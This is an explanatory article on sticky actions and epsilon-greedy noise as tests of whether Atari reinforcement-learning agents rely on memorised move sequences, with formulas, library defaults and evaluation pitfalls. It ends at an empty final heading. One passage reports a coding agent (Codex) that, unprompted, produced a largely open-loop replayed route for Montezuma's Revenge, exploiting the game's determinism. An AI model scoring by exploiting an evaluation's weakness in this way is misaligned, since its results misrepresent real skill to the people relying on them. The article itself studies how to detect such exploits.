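# Sticky actions and epsilon-greedy noise as robustness tests for Atari reinforcement-learning agents

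## Why a high Atari score can come from memorised moves

Sticky actions and epsilon-greedy noise are two robustness tests for programs that play Atari video games. Since the early 2010s, these games have been a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. On a modern computer the games run with almost no randomness, so the same moves lead to the same game every time, and an agent can score well by repeating a series of moves that once happened to work. A sticky-action test sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of using its new one, and an epsilon-greedy test sometimes replaces the new action with a random one. Researchers use these tests to learn whether an agent can still play when the game changes slightly, or whether its score depends on everything happening exactly as before.

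### How an agent plays

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that lets a program play games on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Most of the experiments below use this software, which is also called the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE. The emulator produces 60 images, called frames, for each second of play. The agent receives the image or the console's 128 bytes of memory, then chooses one of 18 joystick inputs (nine stick positions, each with or without the button). It then gets a reward, usually the change in the player's points since the last step. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game, and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards in that episode.

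Agents usually repeat each chosen action for four frames, which makes 15 decisions a second. Researchers call this number of frames the frame skip. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (2015), Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues evolved neural networks to play six games at four different frame skips. On the submarine game Seaquest, the best results came from networks that skipped 180 frames between decisions. Those networks chose an action only once every three seconds, so they had not learned to react quickly.

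An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a 2015 method that much later work builds on, a neural network takes in the last few frames and estimates how much reward will follow each action. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between each estimate and the sum of the reward received and the estimate for the next moment. Training conventionally lasts 200 million frames, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) puts at about 38 days of real-time play. The training reward depends only on points, and a sequence of moves found by luck that works every time earns as many points as skilled play.

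### Why the same moves give the same game

The Atari 2600 had no source of entropy, meaning no hardware that could supply a game with unpredictable numbers. Programmers who wanted surprises, such as the bat in Adventure that steals and hides items, commonly used a linear feedback shift register, which turns one number into the next by a fixed rule. The output looks random but is determined entirely by the first number, the seed. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that the seed had to be stored in the cartridge and was the same at every start.

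Atari programmers relied on the player to make games unpredictable. Some games drew the next number in a fixed sequence from a register at every frame, including on the title screen. People wait different lengths of time before starting to play, and someone who started half a second later would be thirty numbers further along the sequence. Other games took their randomness from the player's moves. Neither method works when a program plays, because it can start on the same frame and make the same moves every time.

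In the ALE, the emulator state s and joystick input a determine the next state s′. Machado and colleagues write this as p(s′ | s, a) = 1 and report that it holds in almost all games. Every episode also starts from the same state.

When a game is deterministic, a high score doesn't show whether an agent is responding to the screen or repeating memorised moves. A closed-loop policy chooses each action from what it observes. An open-loop policy follows a fixed series of actions, so what it does at step t depends only on t. If we record one episode played by any closed-loop policy that has no randomness of its own, replaying its actions from the same start produces the same frames and therefore the same score, without using the screen. Running more episodes from that start won't separate the two policies, because every episode would be identical.

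Researchers have known about this problem for a decade, but deterministic games are still in everyday use. The ALE's current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, warns that agents can reach top scores by memorising actions while ignoring the screen. The ALE offers two versions of each game by default, and only the newer one has sticky actions switched on. The foundation describes the older one as the most popular. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark and taxonomy of environments with different kinds of randomness, classes Atari without added noise as fully deterministic. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), a language model optimised Python programs for seven Atari games with the sticky probability at zero, and the evaluation on four of them was a single episode. Those programs take the positions of objects on the screen as input,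 so there is no reason to suspect a stored list of moves, but a single undisturbed episode doesn't show how they would cope with a disturbance.

### Stored moves and replayed levels

The simplest way to exploit a deterministic game is to find a sequence of actions that scores well and replay it. Machado and colleagues studied the Brute, an algorithm designed to do this. In 2026 a coding agent arrived at much the same solution without anyone asking for it.

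In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used OpenAI's Codex, which writes, runs and revises code, to produce rule-based players for 57 Atari games without training a neural network. Codex made six attempts at each game, 342 in all, without human hints during them. The frame skip was 1 and sticky actions were off. Montezuma's Revenge is notorious because an agent can explore for a very long time before it earns a point, and an earlier search by Weng had never scored above zero. One of the new attempts reached 400 points. Its program played 86 macro-actions, which are short prepared runs of joystick input, one after another over 1,769 steps, or just under half a minute at one frame per step. The result came from one random seed. Weng calls the route "basically open-loop" and warns readers not to take it for a general Montezuma policy.

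Weng's Breakout program, by contrast, locates the ball and the paddle, works out where the ball will come down after bouncing off the walls, and moves the paddle there. It reached the game's maximum of 864 points. A results table shows only a score for each program, so a reader has to inspect the code to find out which one responds to the screen. A neural network's strategy isn't written in code that a reader could inspect this way.

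Memorisation can also be added to an agent that already plays well without it. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a Ms. Pac-Man agent that gives each pellet, fruit and ghost its own small learner and combines the learners' estimates to choose a direction. The agent scored 25,304 points, compared with a human baseline of 15,693. It still scored 23,770 when episodes began from positions along a human player's game instead of the normal opening, so it did not depend on one particular start.

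They then added a component called executive memory, which recorded every sequence of actions that had completed a level "without any kill". When the same level came round again, it gave the recorded action a value high enough to override the rest of the agent. With this memory, the agent reached 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 episodes, roughly forty times its score without it. The human record was 266,330, and 999,990 is the maximum because the counter then rolls over to zero. The agent had to recognise which level it was in, but after that it played the level open-loop, following the recording whatever the ghosts did. In a 2018 blog post about Go-Explore, another method that relied on determinism, Irpan pointed out that the agent therefore needs to solve each level only once.

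Van Seijen and colleagues openly presented the experiment as a way to exploit a weakness in the usual evaluation, and stated that the memory does not generalise. The usual evaluation starts each game with a random number of do-nothing actions, called random no-ops, which are meant to vary the starting position. This precaution failed in Ms. Pac-Man because the game opens with an inactive spell longer than the longest permitted run of no-ops, so the agent took over at the same point every time. Determinism had also caused trouble earlier in the project. A first version of the agent kept repeating the same bad path, and the team had to mix random values into its choices for the first 50 steps of each episode to stop this.

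### Agents that read the screen and are still brittle

Machado and colleagues wanted a standard protocol that would distinguish "brittle, open-loop solutions" from robust, closed-loop ones. But a closed-loop policy can also be brittle, meaning that its score collapses when play departs slightly from its usual course. A neural network can choose every action from what is on screen and still be brittle, because it learns from the situations it meets. In a deterministic game, those situations come to lie along one narrow route as the policy settles down, and the network's estimates may be little better than guesses even slightly off that route.

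In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found a network that relied on memorised moves. It played Amidar, in which the player walks around a grid, avoids five enemies and earns points for each line segment the first time it is crossed. They wrote their own copy of the game so that they could edit the board. Their agent was an improved DQN that saw the current frame and the three before it. In their opening example, the agent's reward fell about tenfold when they filled in one line segment before play began, although this change if anything brought the agent closer to finishing the level. In the wider experiments, agents that faced a few filled segments or an unfamiliar starting square mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before they had crossed a single segment.

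Added difficulty explains only a small part of the collapse on the edited boards. When Witty and colleagues trained fresh agents on those boards, the agents earned 77 percent of the original agent's normal reward with filled segments and 90 percent with the moved start. The original network's estimates of future reward also fit the narrow-route explanation, since they were close to the truth in the ordinary game and always too high outside it. Agents that had begun each training episode with 50 random actions, and so had seen more of the board, earned almost twice as much on the edited boards.

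Editing the board is a harsher test than disturbing the agent's actions, because it creates positions that no sequence of moves could have produced. Witty and colleagues also ran a test closer to action noise, in which they let the agent play normally for a while, forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions, and then returned control to it. Episodes lasted longer after the random actions than after the edits. The tenfold drop therefore shows how narrow a screen-reading policy can be, but it doesn't predict how sticky actions or epsilon-greedy noise would affect the same agent.

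The 2018 result covered one game and one family of networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents trained by several algorithms on altered versions of 17 games, most of which should be easier or no harder for a person than the originals. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25. Every algorithm's agents still lost a significant part of their score across the set, although IMPALA's stayed above human level on average.

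In one account of Pong, agents learn to judge the ball's height from the computer opponent's paddle, which moves up and down with the ball. If the opponent stands still after returning the ball, agents lose that cue. Training with sticky actions doesn't discourage them from relying on it, because the opponent keeps following the ball no matter how often the agent's own paddle sticks.

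## Setting up a sticky-action test

Sticky actions disturb only the timing of an agent's moves. Software packages apply them at different points and with different defaults, so the same 25 percent repeat probability can be a mild disturbance in one program and a severe one in another.

### The rule and its aims

At frame t the agent requests an action aₜ. The emulator executes an action Aₜ, which may be a different one:

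- Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − p
- Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability p

The stickiness p, which Machado and colleagues write as ς, is usually 0.25. The repeated action is the one the emulator last executed. Machado and colleagues write it with a small a, which a programmer could misread as the action the agent last requested, but their design aims refer to the previous action "executed by the emulator". Suppose the agent switches from left to right and holds right. Under the correct rule, "left" can continue for several frames. If the emulator repeated the last request instead, the delay could never exceed one frame, because by the second frame the last request is already "right".

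Machado and colleagues had three aims:

- The executed action should depend only on the agent's request and the last executed action.
- The noise should not make a game harder for an algorithm that never relied on determinism.
- It should be easy to add to the ALE without changing Stella, the Atari emulator inside it.

Under the first aim, the game may still depend on its past, but only slightly. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows emulator state s and input a without noise. With sticky actions, the next state also depends on the last executed action, b. It is f(s, a) with probability 1 − p and f(s, b) with probability p. Suppose two games are in the same state and both agents request "up". If the last executed action was "left" in the first game and "do nothing" in the second, only the first player can move left for another frame.

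The agent isn't told b, the action that was executed. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, an older copy of the ALE's Python interface, returns the screen, the reward, signals for the end of the game, the number of lives and some frame counts, but not the executed action. An agent can often work it out from how things moved over the last few frames, which most Atari networks receive as input. Hausknecht and Stone considered whether to report the substitution in 2015 and liked neither option, because reporting it would complicate the interface between agent and game, while not reporting it would hide information that might be important. A comparison between two agents should at least report the substitution to both or to neither.

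### How long the old action lasts

Suppose the agent switches from action b to action a and keeps requesting a. The old action runs for exactly k extra frames if k draws in a row repeat it and the next draw does not. The probability of this is

p^k (1 − p).

At p = 0.25, the new action starts on time in 75 percent of cases. It starts one frame late in 18.8 percent, two frames late in 4.7 percent, and three or more frames late in 1.6 percent. Once the new action has run for one frame, the noise has no further effect until the agent changes its action again, because the previous action and the chosen action are the same.

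The old action lasts at least j extra frames with probability p^j, so the average delay is the sum of p^j over j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is p/(1 − p) frames. At p = 0.25, this is one third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

The journal version of the paper gives this formula correctly, but the preprint by Machado and colleagues swaps its two factors, printing (1 − p)^k p in the notation used here. With p = 0.25, the swapped formula would mean that only a quarter of new actions start on time and that the average delay is three frames, nine times the true figure. It also contradicts the rule printed just above it. Readers can easily come across the misprint because the documentation of Gymnasium, the standard Python library for connecting agents to environments, links to the preprint.

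The usual value of p is 0.25 because, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest value at which human play-testers couldn't detect any lag in the controls. This suggests that the setting meets the aim of not changing the difficulty for people. It is weaker evidence about agents, which may depend on exact timing in ways that people can't, and the Farama Foundation warns that p = 0.25 can lower their performance.

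Sticky actions change what the agent does only when it has just changed its chosen action, so a stickiness of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of all frames go wrong. An agent that switches often is affected far more than one that keeps moving in the same direction, and a policy that never changes its action isn't affected at all.

### One draw per frame or one per decision

With the usual frame skip of four, the emulator in Machado and colleagues' version draws at each frame until the new action takes effect, and each draw has a 0.25 probability of repeating the old action. The old action fills all four frames with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.4 percent. On average, it takes up 0.25 + 0.25² + 0.25³ + 0.25⁴ = 0.33 of the four frames.

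Some programs make one random draw per decision, instead of one per frame, and apply the result to all four frames. The new action then has a 25 percent chance of not running at all, and otherwise runs in full.

| At p = 0.25 and frame skip 4 | Draw at every frame | One draw per decision |
|---|---|---|
| New action starts late | 25% | 25% |
| New action loses all four frames | 0.4% | 25% |
| Average loss out of four frames | 0.33 | 1 |
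| Average delay if the agent keeps requesting it | 0.33 frames | 1.33 frames |
| Delay of eight frames or more | 0.0015% | 6.25% |

Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even though a paper could truthfully report "sticky actions, p = 0.25" for both. The second version is much harsher, so an agent tested on it will look more brittle than an equally good agent tested on the first. The play-testers' verdict doesn't apply to the second version either, because with one draw per decision, a quarter of all action changes arrive at least four frames (a fifteenth of a second) late.

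Choosing a smaller p does not make the per-decision version equivalent to the per-frame version. To match the average loss of 0.33 frames out of four, the per-decision version needs p = 0.083, but it would then lose all four frames in 8.3 percent of cases, about 21 times as often as the per-frame version. Matching the rate of complete losses instead would need p = 0.004, which would leave almost every action unaffected. An agent may handle the per-frame version's many small losses quite differently from the per-decision version's fewer, larger ones.

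### Why a stored series of moves fails

If an open-loop policy changes action m times, each change takes effect on time with probability 1 − p, so the whole sequence runs exactly as planned with probability (1 − p)^m. At p = 0.25, this probability is 5.6 percent for 10 changes and about 3 in 10 trillion for 100. If each of the 86 macro-actions in Weng's Montezuma's Revenge program began with just one change of action, the route would run exactly as recorded about twice in 100 billion attempts.

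These figures are the same whether the draw comes at every frame or once per decision. They don't give the probability of a good score, because a move that comes a frame late may do no harm. Errors are harmful to a stored series of actions because they accumulate. Suppose a character walks at constant speed while the stick is held to the right. Each walk may start late, end late or both, so it is too long about as often as it is too short. But the stored actions don't depend on where the character ends up, so the errors add up like steps in a random walk. After 50 separate walks, the character is typically six or seven frames' worth of movement away from its planned position. Along the way, it will probably miss a ladder or meet an enemy that it used to avoid.

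A closed-loop policy can correct for a character that stops short by holding the stick a little longer, so its errors stay about as large as a single slip. Sticky actions can therefore distinguish closed-loop policies from open-loop ones. This is consistent with the Brute's loss of most of its score in all five games that Machado and colleagues tried.

The same reasoning suggests that the test will be weak when a sequence of actions has few changes, or when a delay of a few frames rarely matters in the game.

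### The ledge in Q\*bert

Sticky actions differ from a random delay between the agent and the game, and Machado and colleagues use Q\*bert to explain why. The player in Q\*bert hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the side. Suppose the character is in the air, about to land on a cube at the edge, and the emulator is still executing the direction that started the hop. If the emulator is still executing that direction after the character lands, the character will hop again, off the pyramid. To avoid this, the agent has to switch to "do nothing" in time.

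Under sticky actions, the agent gets a new chance to change its action at every frame. If it requests "do nothing" for the last four frames before landing, the chance that the old direction persists through all four is 0.4 percent. With a random delay, the program draws a waiting time and runs the old action until that time is up. If the wait is ten frames, requesting "do nothing" four frames before landing is too late, and the character goes over the edge.

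How much worse a random delay would be depends on the distribution of its lengths. If a delay of k frames had probability p^k (1 − p), a single switch like this one would be no riskier than under sticky actions. More generally, stickiness differs from a random delay because it determines only which action the emulator executes on the current frame. If the emulator repeats the first action when the agent requests a second, the agent can request a third at the next frame, and the emulator will never execute the second. Agents that choose only every fourth frame can make this change only at their next decision.

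Random frame skip, an older kind of noise in which each action lasts for a random number of frames, has a different drawback. Machado and colleagues point out that every new action takes effect immediately, giving the agent perfect reaction time, but the agent can't respond to anything until the action's random period ends.

### Where the draw happens in the software

The simplest way to get a draw at every frame is to use the ALE's built-in setting. The Farama Foundation's older interface code, for example, passes p to the emulator once, at the start, and then calls the emulator separately for each frame that the agent skips. On each call, the emulator repeats the last executed action with probability p.

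The alternative is a wrapper, a layer of code around the game that alters what goes in or comes out. Gymnasium has one called StickyAction. As the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* shows, it makes one draw each time the program calls the game's step function. What this amounts to depends on the layer underneath:

- Around an environment such as ALE/Pong-v5, where one step already covers four frames, StickyAction makes one draw per decision.
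- Around PongNoFrameskip-v4, where one step is one frame, it makes a draw at every frame, provided that the frame skip is added outside it.
- If the frame skip is added first and StickyAction goes around the outside, it is back to one draw per decision.

In the Farama Foundation's code, Gymnasium's usual Atari preprocessing layer supplies this frame skip by calling the layer beneath it once per skipped frame, so the preprocessing must go outside the sticky wrapper. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, follows this order. Its *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* applies the sticky wrapper first, then the random no-ops, then the frame skip.

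A wrapper can also duplicate a setting that the environment already applies. ALE/Pong-v5 has sticky actions on by default, so adding StickyAction at 0.25 gives each change of action two chances to be delayed, and only 56 percent of changes take effect on time. Stable-Baselines3 warns users to put its Atari wrapper only around the NoFrameskip-v4 environments. Around a v5 environment, the wrapper's four-frame skip would multiply the existing one, and each decision would last 16 frames, more than a quarter of a second.

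Since version 1.1.0, StickyAction has also let users set a repeat duration longer than one step, which can change the nature of the test. Once a repeat begins, the wrapper holds the old action for that many steps and ignores every request in between, which is the random delay of the Q\*bert example. The duration should stay at its default of one. Gymnasium's similarly named RepeatAction wrapper, which the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date to April 2026, is just a frame skip that repeats every action a fixed number of times, with no randomness.

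### Resets and random seeds

Implementations differ on the first frame of an episode, when there is no previous action to repeat. Gymnasium's StickyAction always executes the first action. Stable-Baselines3 treats a no-op as the previous action, so a no-op can replace the agent's first action. If the episode opens with a random number of no-ops that pass through the sticky wrapper, the difference disappears, because the last executed action is then a no-op in both. If a layer beneath StickyAction applies the no-ops, they don't pass through the wrapper, so it still always executes the agent's first action.

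Breakout and a few other games stay frozen until the player presses a button, and the Farama Foundation notes that their episodes never end without that press. Breakout also needs another press after each lost life. A stored series of actions that presses the button for a single frame would lose that press a quarter of the time and might score nothing, but that score would be poor evidence of how well the series copes with disturbed play. Holding the button for four frames, with a separate random draw at each, cuts the risk to 0.4 percent. Where software presses the button automatically at the start, the tester should confirm that the game has begun.

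Sticky actions come from a pseudo-random number generator, and in the Farama Foundation's older interface code, passing a seed at reset restarts that generator. An evaluation script that passes the same seed before every episode therefore repeats the same noise. This makes the game deterministic again, so a series of moves that works in one episode will work in all the others. The script should use a different seed for each episode or set the seed only once. Keeping a list of the seeds makes the test repeatable.

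### Current defaults

According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, the ALE added this option in version 0.5.0, in June 2015. That was nearly three years before the journal paper. The default depends on the interface, even within the ALE's own package. The v5 environments have sticky actions on, but they are off in AtariVectorEnv, a faster interface that runs many copies of a game in parallel, described in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*.

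EnvPool, another program for running many games in parallel, confusingly gives its Atari tasks names that end in v5. According to EnvPool's *Atari* page, their settings follow the older NoFrameskip-v4 environments, with no sticky actions. OpenEnv, which runs environments in containers, also leaves sticky actions off by default, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

| Interface | Default p | Default frame skip |
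|---|---|---|
| ALE v5 environments in Gymnasium | 0.25 | 4 |
| NoFrameskip-v4 environments in Gymnasium | 0 | 1 |
| AtariVectorEnv in the ALE | 0 | 4 |
| EnvPool | 0 | 4 |
| Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 | 0 | 4 |
| Atari environment in OpenEnv | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who trains on AtariVectorEnv or EnvPool and then evaluates on a v5 environment, using default settings throughout, unintentionally runs a sticky-action test. Someone may also wrongly believe that EnvPool's Pong-v5 includes the noise by default. Setting p explicitly every time is safer. The option is called repeat_action_probability in Gymnasium, AtariVectorEnv and EnvPool, but action_repeat_probability in Stable-Baselines3 and on one page of the ALE's documentation.

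The record should also include the ALE version number, because defaults have changed between releases. Until version 0.7.4, in February 2022, the ALE's v5 environments had a default frame skip of five. EnvPool's documentation lists its codebase as ALE 0.7.5, from April 2022, although the ALE had reached 0.12.0 by May 2026. Some environments with older names, such as Adventure-v0 and Adventure-v4, hold each action for a random two, three or four frames, which adds a second source of timing noise. Setting the frame skip to a fixed whole number removes this noise.

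Reading the settings back from a running program catches most mistakes, but a short experiment can also confirm whether the draw happens at every frame or once per decision. It needs a game in which the character responds to the stick immediately and moves at a steady speed. With p at zero, the tester starts with the character standing still, requests a move for one four-frame decision and records how far it goes. The tester repeats this several hundred times at p = 0.25 with different seeds. If the draw happens at every frame, the character should cover the full distance in about 75 percent of trials, three quarters of it in 19 percent and half of it in 5 percent. If it happens once per decision, the character should cover the full distance in about 75 percent of trials and not move in the rest.

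## Setting up a random-action (epsilon-greedy) test

Epsilon-greedy noise replaces the agent's choice with a random action, so it can make the agent do something it would never choose, whereas a sticky action can only make the agent repeat its previous action.

### The rule

At each decision, the agent's own choice goes ahead with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the program instead draws an action at random, with every legal action equally likely. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s, and the game has N legal actions, the disturbed policy is

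π_ε(a | s) = (1 − ε) π(a | s) + ε/N.

"Greedy" refers to agents such as DQN that take the action with the highest estimated value, but the epsilon-greedy rule works for any policy. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model agents, drawing the random action from those the task currently allows.

The random draw can land on the action the agent had already chosen. With n actions, this happens in one of every n draws on average, so an ε of 0.01 alters 0.94 percent of decisions in a game with 18 actions and 0.67 percent in a game with three. The number of legal actions ranges from 3 to 18 depending on the game, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), and 30 of the 57 games in its experiments had all 18.

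The share of random draws that affect play can be lower than 17/18, because different inputs can have the same effect. If a game registers only whether the stick points left or right, it treats six of the 18 inputs as "left", so a third of the draws make no difference to an agent that is already moving left. Machado and colleagues word the rule slightly differently, replacing the agent's action with "another" legal one. A programmer who takes this literally will exclude the agent's own choice, so every draw will select a different input.

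### Exploration in training and noise in evaluation

During training, random actions help an agent explore by making it try moves that its current estimates rank low and learn from the results. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the first version of DQN, ε started at 1, so that every action was random, and fell to 0.1 over the first million frames. During evaluation the agent no longer learns, so random actions only disturb its play. The values of ε for training and evaluation are usually different. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes current practice as using a small ε or none in evaluation, depending on the benchmark's protocol.

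The training and evaluation values of epsilon are easy to confuse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) trained a tuned version of Double DQN, their improved DQN, at 0.01 and evaluated it at 0.001. A blog survey, *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (2017), gives 0.01 for both. In *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement-learning agents, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) list 0.01 as the evaluation value for the 2015 DQN, but the blog survey gives 0.05, which van Hasselt and colleagues also used when they copied DQN's settings. Anyone reproducing an old result should look up both values in the original paper.

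### How the evaluation value fell from 0.05 to 0.001

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used an ε of 0.05, following the first experiments with the ALE. Its comparison with HNeat also gives a reason to keep the noise. HNeat evolves networks that play deterministically, so each network gets the same score every time. HNeat's reported score came from its single best episode, because strategies found this way were unlikely to work under random disturbances. DQN's score was an average over episodes that included random actions, so it had to "generalize across a wide variety of possible situations". DQN's average still beat HNeat's best episode in six of the seven games.

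Hausknecht and Stone suggested in 2015 that ε could be set below 0.05, since a tenth of that amount was enough to derail an agent that had memorised its moves. The value fell soon afterwards, but for a different reason. Van Hasselt and colleagues kept 0.05 in their controlled comparison with DQN to add randomness beyond the random no-ops. For the tuned version, they lowered ε in both training and evaluation because, they said, each change improved performance. This sharply reduced the disturbance. At 15 decisions a second, a five-minute episode at 0.05 contains about 225 random draws, whereas a 30-minute episode at 0.001 contains about 27.

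*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used the same two values, again to try to improve results. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) offered a proof to justify using a smaller ε in evaluation than in training.

Later papers kept 0.001 but explained it differently. Both *The Nature of Temporal Difference Errors in Multi-step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Off-policy Distributional Q(λ)* (2024) state that the small ε prevents the agent from getting stuck. The random actions are meant to help the agent, which is almost the opposite of their purpose in 2013. In Breakout, for example, an agent that doesn't press the button after losing a life waits forever on a frozen screen. Half of the 18 inputs include the button, so at ε = 0.001 a random draw presses it after 2,000 decisions on average, or a little over two minutes.

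A small amount of noise can raise a score. Machado and colleagues note that epsilon-greedy policies tend to outperform greedy ones in the ALE. The undisturbed score in a robustness test should therefore come from episodes with ε at exactly zero, and the tester should check whether any of those episodes ended because the agent was stuck.

Evaluation with an epsilon of 0.001 is still common, but most of the noise now comes from sticky actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) and Blüml and colleagues both use epsilon-greedy noise and sticky actions together.

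| Work | ε at the end of training | ε in evaluation | Stickiness in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| van Hasselt and colleagues, comparison with DQN | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| van Hasselt and colleagues, tuned version | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, main results | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| *Deep Double Q-learning* | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

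Some evaluations use no ε. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) evaluated one of its two kinds of agent with ε = 0.001 and the other with ε = 0. *ANO* (2026) and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) study policy-gradient methods, in which the network gives each action a probability and the agent draws from those probabilities. These agents explore without ε, and both papers take their Atari scores from the last part of training. Because the agents favour actions that the network rates highly, they seldom make the kind of blunder that choosing uniformly at random can produce. To run an epsilon-greedy test on one of these agents, a tester has to add uniformly random actions.

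### Who makes the random draw

In DQN, the agent's own code makes the random draw, so the agent has a correct record of its actions. Training relies on this record because DQN learns from stored pairs of actions and results. If the game software silently replaced an action with a random one, DQN would store the result with the action it had requested instead of the one played. Methods such as *Off-policy Distributional Q(λ)*, which also store the probability of each action, would have wrong probabilities as well.

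Hausknecht and Stone considered having the ALE enforce the noise, which would guarantee that everyone faced the same test. They then had to decide whether to tell the agent about the noise and what to do with the action it requested. The ALE could replace that action with a random one, but the agent would lose its turn. It could instead carry out the requested action and then insert a random one, but the game would advance an extra step before the agent could respond. They concluded that the least bad option was to agree on a standard ε and rely on researchers to implement and report it.

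For evaluation alone, there is less reason to avoid putting the random draw in a wrapper around the game, because the agent isn't learning and a network that sees only the screen receives the same input wherever the draw happens. A wrapper also lets the tester use the same code for every agent. If an agent takes its own last action as an input, the tester has to decide whether to give it the requested action or the executed one.

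Many evaluation scripts already use an ε of 0.001, which the tester should set to zero before adding a wrapper. The sticky-action probability should also be zero unless the aim is to test both kinds of noise together. As with sticky actions, the random seed must differ between episodes.

### How long a random action lasts and which actions are in the draw

Hausknecht and Stone describe choosing at every frame, with probability ε, whether to take a random action. DQN makes this choice once per decision, and the frame skip then repeats any random action for four frames. For the same ε, both versions have the same share of frames with a random action, but the per-frame version has four times as many disturbances, each a quarter as long.

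Short random movements tend to cancel out. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) describes this as a problem for exploration. Agents act so quickly that random actions produce only a slow random walk, and in Seaquest they never produced the sequence needed to surface and dive again. In a robustness test, this makes longer random actions harsher. When an agent replays a stored series of moves, random actions lasting four frames will typically push the character about twice as far off course as the same number of random frames spread out singly. The test report should therefore state the duration of random actions as well as ε.

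The set from which random actions are drawn also affects the test. Castro and colleagues use the minimal set, which leaves out inputs that a game doesn't need, while *Deep Double Q-learning* uses all 18 actions in every game. Suppose a game needs only four actions, one of which presses the button. A draw from the minimal set differs from the agent's choice 75 percent of the time and presses the button 25 percent of the time. A draw from the full set presses it half the time. The simplest choice is the set that the agent used in training, because the agent could then have chosen any of the random actions itself.

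### What a given ε does to a game

Take a game that lasts 12 minutes. At four frames per decision, the agent makes 10,800 decisions. Suppose that 200 of them are dangerous, and that a random action at a dangerous decision is fatal half the time. The probability that the noise never kills the agent is

(1 − ε/2)^200.

| ε | Random draws in the whole game | Random draws at dangerous decisions | Chance of surviving the noise |
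|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 108 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 540 | 10 | 0.6% |

At ε = 0.01, on average 106 of the 108 random draws do no lasting harm, and the outcome depends on the other two. The total number of disruptions is therefore a poor measure of how hard the test is. At the same ε, the agent would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a game with 20 dangerous decisions.

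Most decisions in a typical game probably matter little. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a trained Double DQN agent playing Seaquest valued its best action only about 0.04 above its second best, on average, while the average value of a position was about 15. A random action may be much worse than the second best, but the small gap suggests that many choices are nearly interchangeable. Castro and colleagues likewise found little difference between scores in training, at ε = 0.01, and in evaluation, at ε = 0.001. However, *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* uses five games chosen because one wrong action can end the episode. In those games, agents designed to allow for their own random actions did better at ε = 0.001 than at ε = 0.01.

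A very small ε can also leave a short game with no random actions. A one-minute game has 900 decisions, so at ε = 0.001 there is a 41 percent chance that none of them is random. If the game is otherwise deterministic and always starts from the same state, a stored series of moves will get its full score in every episode without a random action.

### Why no ε matches a given stickiness

A repeated action can be fatal, as at the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert, but the agent at least chose it recently. A random action can send the character over the edge even when the agent has been careful to stay away from it. Machado and colleagues list this interference as the main drawback of random-action noise, and its match with the most common form of exploration as its advantage.

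Sticky actions also have no effect while the agent keeps requesting the same action, whereas epsilon-greedy can substitute a random action at any decision. One could match the two tests by the number of frames on which the game executes the wrong action. With sticky actions applied at every frame (p = 0.25) and 18 available actions, an agent that changes its action at half of its decisions would need an ε of about 0.044. An agent that changes at one decision in twenty would need about 0.0044. The matching ε therefore depends on the agent as well as the game.

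Matching the number of wrong frames still wouldn't match the harm they do. Suppose again that a random action at a dangerous decision is fatal half the time, and compare three kinds of danger:

| What the agent must do to survive | Risk per dangerous decision at p = 0.25 | ε that gives the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep holding the same direction, as on a narrow bridge | 0 | 0 |
| Change its action within four frames | 0.4% | 0.008 |
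| Change its action on one exact frame | 25% | 0.5 |

With an ε of 0.008, the epsilon-greedy test would be as dangerous as sticky actions in the second case, far too harsh in the first and far too mild in the third. Most games mix these situations, so it is more informative to run the epsilon-greedy test at several values of ε, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and report the scores separately from those under sticky actions.

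## Checking the tests on agents known to memorise

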